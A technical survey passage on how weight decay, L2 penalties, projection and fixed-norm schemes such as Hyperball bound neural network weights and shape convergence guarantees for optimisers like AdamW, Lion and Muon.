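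The permitted steps are very small. In a three-layer experiment by Nguegnang and colleagues, with p = 5 and λ = 10⁻⁵, r was about 18, so the formula limits the first step to 3 × 10⁻⁵. With four layers, p = 7 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, the limit is about 10⁻⁸. In their runs with p = 2 and a first step of 0.9, which violates the theorem's conditions, the weights still stayed bounded at both depths.

A short argument that isn't in their paper suggests why. For one example with output z and target y, scaling all the weights scales z by the H-th power, so the inner product of the loss gradient with w is H⟨z − y, z⟩. This is never below −H‖y‖²/4, however large the weights are. Let C be the largest value of H‖y‖²/4 in the data. With the ordinary L2 penalty, one SGD step from w to w′ then satisfies

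‖w′‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηλ)‖w‖² + 2ηC + η²G²,

where G is the length of the longest penalised gradient on any example inside a ball of radius R. If R² is at least ‖w₀‖² and 2C/λ, and η is at most 2C/G² and 1/(2λ), the right side never exceeds R². SGD therefore stays in the ball. With three layers, targets of length 1 and λ = 0.0001, R is about 122 or the starting norm, whichever is larger. The high exponent thus seems to be a feature of the published proof. With λ = 0 this argument gives no bound, and Nguegnang and colleagues describe boundedness without a penalty as still open.

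For networks with one hidden layer, Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, show that a strong L2 penalty confines every neuron. The network's output is the average of m neurons, and SGD uses each example only once. Suppose that targets are at most A in size, that a neuron with weights θ outputs at most b + c‖θ‖, and that the gradient of this output has length at most M. Let γ be the step size divided by m. The average length a of the neurons' weight vectors then satisfies

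aₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γ(λ − Mc))aₖ + γM(A + b).

If λ > Mc and γλ ≤ 1, the average stays bounded. Substituting its bound into the update for a single neuron bounds that neuron's weight vector too. No neuron's weight vector becomes longer than the larger of M(A + b)/(λ − Mc) and the maximum length allowed at the start. This holds for any number of neurons and steps.

The required penalty can seriously harm the fit. The same derivation applies to linear neurons θx with input 1 and target 1, for which M = c = 1 and λ must exceed 1. At the penalised minimum, θ = 1/(1 + λ), so the network outputs less than half the target. The assumptions also exclude the usual neuron aσ(w·x + b) when training adjusts a, because its derivative with respect to w is proportional to a and so has no fixed bound.

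Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) made an earlier check of this kind in *An Optimistic Acceleration of AMSGrad for Nonconvex Optimization*. Their convergence theorem for a relative of Adam assumes bounded weights, which they verified for fully connected sigmoid networks with an L2 penalty, bounded inputs and a loss with a bounded derivative. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, which limits the last layer's loss gradient however large the weights are. Once the last layer is bounded, the gradient of the layer before it is bounded too, and so on back to the input.

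### How far the penalty moves the minimum

For the quadratic loss L(w) = (a/2)(w − c)², with its minimum at c ≠ 0, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proves that gradient descent with a constant penalty coefficient λ converges to ac/(a + λ) from every starting point, if the steps are small enough and have an infinite sum. With a = 1, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.909 instead of 1. Shrinking the step size over time does not remove this bias, because it scales the gradient and penalty terms of the update by the same factor.

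The loss at the limit exceeds the minimum by (a/2)(λ/(a + λ))²c², or about 0.004 in this example. With a = 0.01, GD stops at 0.091, more than nine tenths of the way from the true minimum to the origin, but the extra loss is again 0.004 because the loss is so flat. The extra loss is greatest when a = λ, where it equals λc²/8. A penalty can therefore move the weights a long way in flat directions while raising the training loss only slightly.

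For a general network, let w\* be the smallest weights that minimise L. The training loss at a global minimiser of F is at most (λ/2)‖w\*‖² above the minimum of L. If λ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.005 for ‖w\*‖ = 10, but 0.5 for ‖w\*‖ = 100, which may be too large to be useful. GD is also not guaranteed to find a global minimiser of F.

A penalty that is too strong stops the network from fitting the data at all. In the two-weight network, the minimisers of F satisfy ab = 1 − λ when λ is below 1. At λ = 1 they merge at the origin, where the network outputs zero.

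### Letting the penalty fade

One remedy is to reduce λ during training. In the July 2026 paper, Apte multiplies the decay coefficient by ηₜ/η_max, the current step size as a fraction of its peak. The update for SGD becomes

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ληₜ²/η_max)wₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where gₜ is the stochastic gradient of L. Aaron Defazio had proposed the same rule earlier to counter the growth of gradients late in training. Apte's justification is that the shrinkage is now of order ηₜ². With a schedule such as ηₜ = η_max/(1 + t), the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one, so the gradients can move the weights any distance while the total effect of the decay is limited. On the shifted quadratic, GD then converges to c.

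For non-convex losses, Apte proves that a weighted average of the squared gradients of L tends to zero. This theorem, however, assumes that the weights stay bounded on average, which is the property that a constant penalty was meant to supply. If GD lowers the current penalised loss at every step while the coefficient falls from λ₀ to λₜ, the earlier argument gives only

‖wₜ‖² ≤ (λ₀/λₜ)‖w₀‖² + 2L(w₀)/λₜ,

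and the right side goes to infinity as λₜ tends to zero. The weights really can diverge. In the one-weight logistic problem, the total shrinkage is too small to stop the gradient from pushing w to infinity. Strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive constant, need no such assumption, because the loss itself pulls the weights back.

In practice, training stops before the penalty reaches zero. If the step size ends at a tenth of its peak, the penalty coefficient does too, and the permitted radius grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On the quadratic, the penalised minimum moves from 0.909 to 0.990 as λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the step size never changes, scaled and constant decay are the same rule.

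Apte also tested scaled decay on language models with 73 million to 932 million parameters. The optimiser was Muon, which equalises the strength of each matrix update across directions, and the step size ended at a tenth of its peak. Scaled decay matched constant decay's best validation loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps. For the largest model, it needed 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both rules used λ = 0.1, so the scaled runs had less decay in total, and a smaller constant λ might have produced some of the same gain. Decoupled decay under Muon also isn't equivalent to an L2 penalty, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the bias seen in the quadratic.

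## Forcing the weights to stay inside a fixed set

An L2 penalty keeps the weights within a radius that depends on λ and the starting loss. A hard constraint fixes the region before training begins, so a proof can use a finite β throughout. However, training now solves a different problem, whose solution may lie on the edge of the region. Decoupled weight decay can also confine the weights to a fixed region without an explicit constraint.

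### Projected gradient descent

Let C be a closed, bounded and convex set of weights, such as a ball or a box. Projected GD takes an ordinary step from w to v = w − η∇L(w), and then moves to the point of C nearest to v:

wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)).

The projection Π leaves v unchanged if v is in C. If C is the ball ‖w‖ ≤ R, Π multiplies any v outside the ball by R/‖v‖. If C is a box, Π clips each weight to its permitted interval.

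C is closed and bounded, so a continuous loss has a minimiser on it, and a twice continuously differentiable loss has bounded gradient and curvature there. C is also convex, so it contains the line segment between any two iterates. One can therefore compute the smoothness constant β over C and then choose the step size η, without knowing the path the iterates will take.

The descent lemma needs only a small change. The nearest point w⁺ = Π(v) satisfies ⟨v − w⁺, z − w⁺⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in C, since otherwise a short move towards z would bring it closer to v. Setting z = w gives ‖w⁺ − w‖² ≤ −η⟨∇L(w), w⁺ − w⟩, and smoothness then implies

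L(w⁺) ≤ L(w) − (1/η − β/2)‖w⁺ − w‖².

If η is below 2/β, every step that moves the weights lowers the loss. With η = 1/β, at least one of the first t steps has squared length at most 2(L(w₀) − L\*)/(βt), where L\* is now the lowest loss on C. Without a constraint, each step has length η‖∇L(w)‖, so this reduces to the earlier bound on the gradient.

With a constraint, short steps need not mean a small gradient. The weights stop moving exactly when

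⟨∇L(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in C,

so that no direction into the set lowers the loss to first order. Such a w is a constrained stationary point. In the interior of C this condition requires a zero gradient, but on the boundary the gradient can be large if the descent direction points out of the set.

### Solutions that exist only because of the boundary

For the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², restricting both weights to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 limits the curvature to at most 1.75, so any step size below about 1.14 lowers the loss. From (0.3, 0.2), both weights grow until they reach 0.5. Training ends there, with a product of 0.25 and a loss of ½(0.75)² ≈ 0.281. The gradient at that point is (−0.375, −0.375), and without the restriction, GD would continue to a perfect fit.

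The lowest loss in this box is 0.281. A constraint can also trap training at a poor point when the allowed set contains a perfect fit. If both weights may range from −2 to 0.5, the box contains (−1, −1), where the loss is zero, but projected GD from (0.3, 0.2) with small steps still ends at (0.5, 0.5). This point is a poor local minimum only because of the box, since the unconstrained loss has no poor local minima.

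If the whole path of plain GD lies inside C, the projection never acts and the constraint has no effect. A theorem about projected GD usually doesn't prove that the path stays inside C. It proves convergence to a constrained stationary point, and one must still check whether that point is in the interior. Restricting the weights to C doesn't guarantee a PL inequality either, since both boxes above contain the saddle at the origin.

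### When a penalty and a constraint differ

*Projection Based Weight Normalization for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes weight decay as a soft constraint and projection as a hard one. For a convex loss L, the two correspond closely. Given a radius R, there is normally a λ for which a minimiser of L on the ball ‖w‖ ≤ R also minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². If the ball contains a minimiser of L, then λ = 0.

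Even without convexity, if w minimises the penalised loss, then it also minimises L on the ball of radius ‖w‖, because any weights in the ball with a lower L would also have a lower penalised loss. The converse can fail for networks. A minimiser of L on a ball may not minimise the penalised loss for any penalty strength, and this can happen in a network with only three weights.

Let L = ½(abc − 1)², and require a² + b² + c² ≤ 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, abc is at most (1/3)^(3/2) ≈ 0.192, which it reaches when a = b = c = 1/√3. The lowest possible loss is therefore about 0.326.

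Now replace the constraint with a penalty. For a given positive product, equal weights again have the smallest norm, so it is enough to consider a = b = c = x, for which

F(x) = ½(x³ − 1)² + (3λ/2)x².

At x = 0 this equals ½. Subtracting gives

F(x) − ½ = x²(½x⁴ − x + 3λ/2),

so a positive x is better than zero only if λ is below (2x − x⁴)/3. This expression is largest where x³ = ½, and its value there is about 0.397. For any larger λ, the global minimiser is zero. As λ falls through 0.397, the minimiser jumps to a product of 0.5, and as λ falls further the product rises towards 1. No value of λ gives 0.192.

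The constrained solution is not a local minimiser of the penalised loss F for any λ. A non-zero stationary point with equal weights satisfies λ = x − x⁴, so the constrained solution is stationary only when λ ≈ 0.466. F then has a local maximum in x at that point, because the product of the weights is below 0.25. GD on F would move away from the point where projected GD settles.

Non-convexity alone doesn't cause the mismatch between constraints and penalties. In the two-weight network, the constraint a² + b² ≤ R² gives a product of R²/2 when R² is below 2, and the penalty gives a product of 1 − λ when λ is below 1, so the two agree when λ = 1 − R²/2. With three weights, no penalty matches a constraint that limits the sum of squares to a value between 0 and about 1.89.

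### The constraint hidden in decoupled weight decay

Write the optimiser's update as u, so that a step with decoupled weight decay is

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)Wₜ − ηuₜ.

With γ = ηλ, the same step is

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)Wₜ + γ(−uₜ/λ).

If γ is between 0 and 1, the new weights lie on the segment between the old weights and the point −uₜ/λ. If every update uₜ also has norm at most 1, then −uₜ/λ lies in the ball of radius 1/λ. When the old weights are in this ball, the whole segment is too, so weights that start in the ball never leave it. This holds for any loss, even with noisy gradients.

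*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) also covers weights that start outside the ball. At each step, the weights' distance to the ball, measured in the same norm, is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the ball has radius 10 and the distance halves at least once every 6,900 steps or so.

Xie and Li identify the rewritten step as a step of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimising a function over a convex set without projecting. Each step finds the point of the set where the linear approximation of the loss is lowest, and moves a fraction γ of the way there. If the set is the ball of radius 1/λ and u is the steepest-ascent direction of norm 1, that point is −u/λ. Weight decay therefore turns a method for unconstrained problems into Frank-Wolfe on this ball.

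The choice of norm determines the shape of the ball. Sign descent replaces each coordinate of the gradient with its sign, so the largest entry of each update has size 1, and the ball is a box in which no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. On the two-weight loss with λ = 2, sign descent from (0.3, 0.2) converges to (0.5, 0.5), as does projected GD with both weights capped at 0.5. An L2 penalty with λ = 2 would send both weights to zero.

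Weight decay imposes a hidden constraint on the weights under sign descent, but under plain GD it is just an L2 penalty, because GD's updates are proportional in size to the gradient. On the one-weight logistic problem with λ = 0.1, GD with decay stops at about 1.6, while sign descent with decay goes to 10.

Ding, Xiao and Toh (2023), in *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning*, objected that AdamW, the usual combination of Adam with decoupled decay, lacked a clearly defined objective. They modified Adam so that it rescales the decay term in the same way as the gradient average. Limit points of their method are stationary points of the L2-penalised loss.

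### What the theorems prove for AdamW, Lion and Muon

Xie and Li identified an objective for AdamW the following year. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a steady gradient produces an update close to 1 or −1. Xie and Li proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising L with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. If L is convex, the limit minimises L under this constraint.

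The theorem leaves open whether AdamW converges. It also requires step sizes that never increase and have an infinite sum, and the average of the squared gradient must have at least as long a memory as the average of the gradient. Xie and Li give a counterexample in which the squared-gradient average has the shorter memory. AdamW can also move the weights outside the box. With the common memory settings of 0.9 and 0.999, one large gradient after a long run of tiny ones produces an update of about 3.2. Xie and Li therefore bound the average size of the updates instead of each one.

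Lion uses only the signs of a gradient average, so no coordinate of its update exceeds 1 in size, and the box bound holds exactly. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) summarises two results from 2024. The first is that Lion with weight decay minimises the loss inside this box. The second is that it approaches KKT points at a rate of order √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of weights and T is the number of steps.

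Muon works on whole matrices. It replaces every non-zero singular value of the gradient average by 1, which gives an update of spectral norm 1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that Muon with decoupled decay solves the problem of minimising the loss over matrices of spectral norm at most 1/λ. To measure progress, they use the score

‖∇L(W)‖\_tr + ⟨λW, ∇L(W)⟩,

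where the first term is the sum of the gradient's singular values. Inside the ball, the score is zero exactly at KKT points. With a fixed batch size, their bound on the smallest expected score in T steps is of order 1/√T plus a noise term that more steps do not remove. Under further conditions, and with step sizes that have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, the weights converge to the KKT points with probability 1.

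These regions can differ greatly in size. Every matrix of spectral norm at most 10 has entries of at most 10 in absolute value, but a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries all equal 10 has spectral norm 10,000. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between the two kinds of step and guarantees only that the weights stay in the larger region, Lion's box.

The hidden ball gives convergence proofs a radius that is known in advance and doesn't depend on the path training takes. Chen and colleagues still assume a single smoothness constant for the whole space, which deep networks lack. If training starts inside the ball, a constant that holds only there could replace this assumption, but it may be too large to be useful. For a chain of ten scalar weights, each at most 10 in absolute value, it is at least 10¹⁸.

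Apte, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, use weight decay to justify an assumption of bounded weights. Their optimiser moves a fast copy of the weights with a constant step size and returns a running average of that copy. The convergence theorem assumes that the fast copy stays in a fixed ball. They note that projection could enforce this, then prove that applying decay to the fast copy also keeps it bounded. With their scaling factor of 0.2 and decay coefficient λ = 0.05, the root-mean-square weight in a matrix is eventually at most about 4. However, the convergence theorem covers the update without decay, so this bound applies to a slightly different algorithm.

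The bound mattered in the experiments. In long runs with a 125-million-parameter language model, the validation loss diverged without weight decay. Applying decay at the point where the algorithm evaluates gradients only delayed the divergence, while applying it to the fast copy of the weights prevented it.

A small change to the decay rule can remove the hidden constraint. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies decay to a weight only when the optimiser's own update doesn't push that weight away from zero. The quantity that falls during training then no longer includes a term for the constraint. On the one-weight logistic problem with a positive start, the updates always push the weight away from zero, so the rule never applies decay and the weight grows without limit.

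### Whether the hidden constraint is ever active

The box allows individual weights of up to 10 when λ = 0.1 and up to 100 when λ = 0.01. *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm* (2025) reports that small initial weights and modest weight decay, such as λ = 0.01, kept the weights inside the box in its experiments with AdamW. Its convergence analysis builds on that observation.

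*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves a similar statement for Lion. If a run has K steps, ηλ is at most 1/(2K), and no weight starts above half the limit, then each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ηλ of the gap between a weight and the limit. At least half of the initial gap remains after K steps, so no weight exceeds three quarters of the limit. The constraint is therefore never active, and the paper proves convergence to a stationary point of the original loss.

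Its condition on the decay is strict. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it holds for at most 5,000 steps, and for 100,000 steps, ηλ would have to be 20 times smaller. But the proof allows for the worst case, in which every update pushes the weight in the same direction. Updates that change sign leave a much larger gap.

### Does the decay slow convergence?

Yang, He and Li (2026), in *Convergence of Spectral Descent for Non-smooth Optimization*, compare guarantees with and without decay for spectral descent, which is Muon without the running average. They assume the loss is convex, changes by at most G per unit of distance, and is sharp, meaning it rises by at least μ per unit of distance from the nearest minimiser. The absolute value function is an example.

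The paper proves that, without decay, the distance to the minimisers falls geometrically. With decay, the distance to the constrained minimisers after T steps falls only like 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many steps. The paper attributes this slowdown directly to decay. Each Frank-Wolfe step moves the weights a fraction γ of the way towards a point on the edge of the ball, and γ has to shrink over time for the weights to settle.

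This compares two upper bounds that rest on different assumptions. The geometric rate requires μ/G to exceed √(1 − 1/r), where r is the largest rank of the gradients. For r = 100, the ratio must exceed 0.995, so the loss must rise at almost the same rate in every direction. The theorem with decay does not have this requirement. It also uses a modified rule for choosing the gradient and a step size proportional to 1/(t + 3).

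A one-weight example suggests that the slower rate comes from this schedule and not from decay itself. Suppose L(w) = |w − 1| and λ = 0.1, and sign descent with decay starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, which is multiplied by 0.6 after every step. Near w = 1 the decay term is only about a tenth the size of the sign update, so it can't reverse the direction of the step. The error after t steps is at most 0.6ᵗ, so convergence is geometric. The same reasoning applies to matrices when the geometric theorem's condition holds with some margin and λ times the norm of the minimiser is small. Yang and colleagues have shown that their guarantee becomes slower with decay, in a convex setting that excludes deep networks, but not that decay must slow training.

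### Projection in reinforcement learning proofs

Proofs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, often add a projection because the algorithms can diverge. One well-known danger is the "deadly triad", in which a program estimates future rewards from a limited set of features, trains towards targets that contain its own estimates, and learns from data collected by another strategy. Practitioners often compute the targets with a target network, a slowly changing copy of the weights.

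Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, update the copy θ from the main weights w by

θₜ₊₁ = Π₁(θₜ + αₜ(Π₂(wₜ) − θₜ)),

where Π₁ projects onto a ball of radius R₁ and Π₂ onto a smaller ball of radius R₂. With Π₁ alone, θ might return to the boundary infinitely often, and it would be unclear where it converges. The second projection removes this difficulty. For αₜ between 0 and 1, the new θ is a weighted average of a point in the larger ball and a point in the smaller one, so it is already inside the larger ball and Π₁ has nothing to do. This is the same averaging argument that confines weights under decoupled decay.

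Zhang and colleagues also show that the projections do not change the limit if both balls are large enough, because an L2 penalty on the main weights ensures that the limit lies inside them. For evaluating a fixed strategy with discounted rewards, the theorem requires R₁ to exceed ‖r‖/(2ξ√λ) + 1, where r lists the expected reward for every combination of situation and action, and ξ is a constant between 0 and 1. With ξ = ½ and λ = 0.01, this threshold is 11 if ‖r‖ = 1, but 1,001 if there are 10,000 combinations with an expected reward of 1 each. The penalty itself still shifts the limit, and the proof covers only estimates that are linear in the weights.

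Deep networks offer no comparable way to locate the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (October 2026), Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis train a graph neural network to decide how a regulator should distribute capital among banks. They use REINFORCE, which adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and they clip every weight and bias to a fixed interval after each update.

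They justify the box with a chain of K tanh layers, each with one weight of size b. When b is above √3, the smoothness constant of the output is at least about 0.77b^(2K−2). For ten layers, this lower bound is about 200,000 at b = 2 and 300 million at b = 3. Raising the cap even modestly can therefore greatly reduce the step size the theory permits.

Detering and colleagues prove that the weights approach the set of constrained stationary points with probability 1, provided that the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares and that this set contains no open region. They also give a bound, after a finite number of steps, on the part of the gradient that doesn't point out of the box. For a fixed batch size, this bound levels off at a value inversely proportional to the batch size, so it tends to zero only if the batches grow. The ordinary gradient is zero at any limit point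 strictly inside the box, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the limit points will be there. At the corner (0.5, 0.5) of the two-weight example, the bounded quantity is zero while the gradient is not.

A constraint can also express knowledge about the solution. *Learning Compact Neural Networks with Regularization* (Oymak, 2018) studies projected GD for a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, trained on data generated by another network of the same form. If most of the true weights are known to be zero, projecting onto sparse matrices reduces the amount of data needed. The weights then converge geometrically to the true ones, but only if their initial relative error is of order 1/h, or about 1% for 100 neurons, ignoring constants.

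### Weight limits in practice

Practitioners have imposed hard limits on weights for reasons unrelated to convergence proofs. A max-norm limit caps the length of each neuron's vector of incoming weights. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues used one in 2014 with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and it let them use large step sizes without the weights growing out of control. The cap only loosely bounds a whole layer. With a limit of 3 on each of 1,000 neurons, the layer's matrix can still have a spectral norm of about 95. If the limit leaves out the biases or the output layer, the permitted set is unbounded.

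Huang and colleagues went further and rescaled each neuron's incoming weights to length 1. In a ReLU network without normalisation, this rescaling changes the network's output, and the loss jumped early in training when they rescaled only at long intervals. Batch normalisation removes the problem because it makes the output independent of the length of these weights. Later optimisers that hold the norm fixed rely on the same property.

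Weight clipping in Wasserstein GANs is a well-known example of a constraint that harms training. These systems train an image generator against a second network, the critic, whose output must not change too quickly as its input changes. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced the method in 2017 and enforced this limit by clipping every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, though they called clipping a terrible way to do it. Later that year, Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped weights piled up at the two ends of the interval and that the critic learned overly simple functions. Its gradients also vanished or exploded with depth unless the clipping limit was carefully tuned. They replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient with respect to its input, which controls the rate of change without capping individual weights.

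## How weight decay settles the weight norm, and what changes when the norm is fixed

Most current networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. If one of these directly follows a weight matrix W, doubling W doubles the vector Wx, but the normalisation undoes the doubling, so the network's output stays the same. Such weights are scale-invariant, meaning that L(cW) = L(W) for every c > 0, so W affects the loss L only through its direction, W/‖W‖.

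An L2 penalty doesn't limit the complexity of a network whose weights are scale-invariant, because such weights can represent the same functions at any norm. The classical argument that it limits complexity relies on steep functions needing large weights. With scale-invariant weights, dividing W by 1,000 cuts the penalty by a factor of a million and changes no prediction. The penalised loss has no minimiser, since the penalty can come arbitrarily close to zero but normalisation is undefined at W = 0. The earlier argument that a penalty guarantees a minimiser assumed a continuous loss. Weight decay still affects how such networks train, because the norm controls how fast the direction of the weights changes.

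### Why the norm sets the speed of learning

Differentiating L(cW) = L(W), first with respect to c and then with respect to W, gives

⟨W, ∇L(W)⟩ = 0 and ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras a plain GD step gives

‖Wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖Wₜ‖² + η²‖∇L(Wₜ)‖².

Without weight decay, the norm can only grow. Doubling the norm halves the gradient and doubles the step needed for a given change of direction, so GD turns the weights only a quarter as fast. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), Twan van Laarhoven derived the corresponding effective learning rates, which are proportional to η/‖W‖² for SGD and to η/‖W‖ for Adam, whose updates have about the same length regardless of gradient size.

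The curvature of a scale-invariant loss also changes with the norm, in proportion to 1/‖W‖². For example, the two-weight loss 1 − w₁/‖w‖ is lowest when w points along the first axis. Its largest curvature is 0.01 at a minimum with norm 10, and 10,000 at a minimum with norm 0.01. Small weights break smoothness here, unlike in the two-weight network f(x) = abx, where large weights did, so a convergence proof for scale-invariant weights needs a lower bound on the norm.

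### The equilibrium norm

In the decoupled step Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)Wₜ − ηuₜ, decay shrinks the weights while the updates tend to lengthen them. Suppose that the updates uₜ are random, have length U and are uncorrelated with the current weights. The cross term then averages to zero, so the expected squared norm S satisfies

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²Sₜ + η²U².

Setting Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ = R² gives R² = ηU²/(2λ − ηλ²). For small ηλ, the equilibrium norm is therefore

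R ≈ U√(η/(2λ)).

An update of length ηU turns a weight vector of length R by about ηU/R ≈ √(2ηλ) radians. This angular step depends only on the product ηλ, while the norm depends on the ratio η/λ.

| η | λ | Equilibrium norm | Angular step (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.071U | 0.028 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.141U | 0.028 |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.100U | 0.040 |

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with AdamW at the first two settings. The loss curves were nearly identical, and the norms of the attention matrices they examined were roughly twice as large at the second setting, as the formula predicts. Adding momentum doesn't change this conclusion. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, their formula for AdamW gives almost the same equilibrium norm and a smaller angular step, about 0.0065 at both settings.

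Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, called ηλ the intrinsic learning rate and used a stochastic differential equation to show how it governs the speed of learning over time. Their experiments suggested that the number of steps to equilibrium is proportional to 1/(ηλ), which is 2,500 at the first two settings. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analysed individual neurons and distinguished a transient phase from the equilibrium that follows.

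Wen and colleagues' derivation uses a very simplified model. It treats the gradients as independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, holds η and λ constant, and assumes an infinitely long history. It leaves out the average gradient, the part that lowers the loss. If the updates consistently pointed the same way, the norm could approach U/λ, the radius of the hidden ball that decoupled decay imposes. At the first two settings, U/λ is about 71 times the equilibrium norm for pure noise. Typical weights may therefore stay far inside the ball, but only if noise dominates the updates.

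In this model the weights keep changing after their norm settles. The expected inner product between the weights now and k steps later is (1 − ηλ)ᵏR². With ηλ = 0.0004, the correlation falls to 37% after 2,500 steps and to 2% after 10,000, so the weights can change direction almost completely while the norm stays flat.

Plain SGD has the same angular step but a different equilibrium norm. If the gradient has length G/‖W‖, balancing its effect against weight decay gives a norm R with R⁴ ≈ ηG²/(2λ), and the angular step is again √(2ηλ). When training succeeds and G falls towards zero, decay keeps shrinking the weights, and the curvature grows until it exceeds the classical limit of 2/η. Constant decay therefore generally prevents GD with a fixed step size from settling at a perfect fit in a scale-invariant network.

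### Hyperball

Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, fixes the norm directly instead of leaving weight decay to settle it. It wraps around an existing optimiser such as Adam or Muon. Let R be the norm of a matrix at the start of training, and let N(X) = X/‖X‖. The matrix then follows

Wₜ₊₁ = R · N(Wₜ − ηR · N(uₜ)).

Every trial step has length ηR, where η is the learning rate, and the outer rescaling returns the weights to norm R. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, the step turns them by about η radians, so a constant η of 0.028 gives the same rate of turning as the first two settings in the table.

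The method has no decay coefficient to tune. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, proved that weight decay has no first-order effect when the weights are held on a sphere of fixed norm. Decay shortens the weights, and the rescaling lengthens them again. The only remaining effect is a slight increase in the learning rate, by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ), or 0.04% when ηλ = 0.0004.

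Hyperball applies to the attention and feedforward matrices. Adam still trains the embeddings and the gains (adjustable multipliers inside the normalisation layers) without fixing their norms. Wen and colleagues point out that a gain can absorb the scale of the matrix next to it, so fixing the matrix's norm need not restrict what the network can compute. But the gains can grow without limit, so Hyperball does not confine the whole weight vector to a bounded set, which makes convergence harder to prove. A sphere is also not convex, so the descent argument for projected GD does not apply directly.

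Wen and colleagues estimated that, at 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20–30% more training tokens (word fragments) to reach the same loss as Muon with Hyperball (MuonH), and about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. MuonH's advantage grew with the length of training.

Other results were less clear. On a public benchmark that uses a small language model, Adam with weight decay took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of about 3.28, while Adam with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss in 4,875 steps. Muon took 3,325 steps with either method. In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter MuonH run finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW baseline after 159 billion tokens. However, Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand, and the runs differed in optimiser as well as norm control, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Hyperball.

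Hyperball also made the best learning rate less sensitive to the network's depth and width. In sweeps from 4 to 512 layers and from width 128 to 2,048, the best rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2–4 with weight decay. Neighbouring rates in the sweep differed by a factor of √2, so a variation of 1.4 is only one step between tested rates.

Ren and colleagues dispute the claim about depth. In a residual network, the layers' changes add up. If each layer's contribution is multiplied by 1/√H, where H is the number of layers, then in their analysis MuonH's learning rate must also fall as 1/√H. Going from 4 to 512 layers would reduce it by a factor of about 11. Their argument bounds the worst case, in which the layers' changes reinforce one another, so it doesn't rule out a smaller drift in particular models.

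They also found that the best rate falls with the number of training tokens T as T^(−0.32), so training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves it. With rules for width, depth and tokens, MuonH was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline at their largest budget. Fixing the norm removed the need to tune λ, but η still had to be chosen carefully.

### When a fixed norm makes no difference

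Fixing the norm of scale-invariant weights changes the course of training, which is puzzling because the norm has no effect on the output. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues resolved this puzzle in *HyperTransfer* (September 2026) by proving that a run with weight decay and a fixed-norm run produce the same losses at every step if their learning rates and their optimisers' internal states match.

Let w be the weights of the run with decay and v the weights of the fixed-norm run, where ‖v‖ always equals R. Both runs start with the same weights and use the same examples in the same order. The fixed-norm run also keeps a number s, which starts at R and tracks what ‖w‖ would be. Suppose that w = (s/R)v at some step, so the two weight vectors point in the same direction.

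1. By scale invariance, multiplying the gradient at v by R/s gives the gradient at w. If the fixed-norm run feeds this rescaled gradient into its momentum, both optimisers produce the same update u.
2. The fixed-norm run uses the learning rate η‖u‖/((1 − ηλ)s). Its trial point is then v − ηRu/((1 − ηλ)s), which equals R/((1 − ηλ)s) times (1 − ηλ)w − ηu.
3. The last expression is the next w. The trial point is a positive multiple of it, so after rescaling to norm R the two runs still point the same way.
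4. The fixed-norm run computes the new s as the length of (1 − ηλ)(s/R)v − ηu, for which it already has every ingredient.

By induction, the directions and the losses agree throughout training. The same proof covers AdamW. The matched learning rate depends on s and u, so it differs between matrices and is known only as training proceeds. The two methods will generally not match if they run with the same preset schedule.

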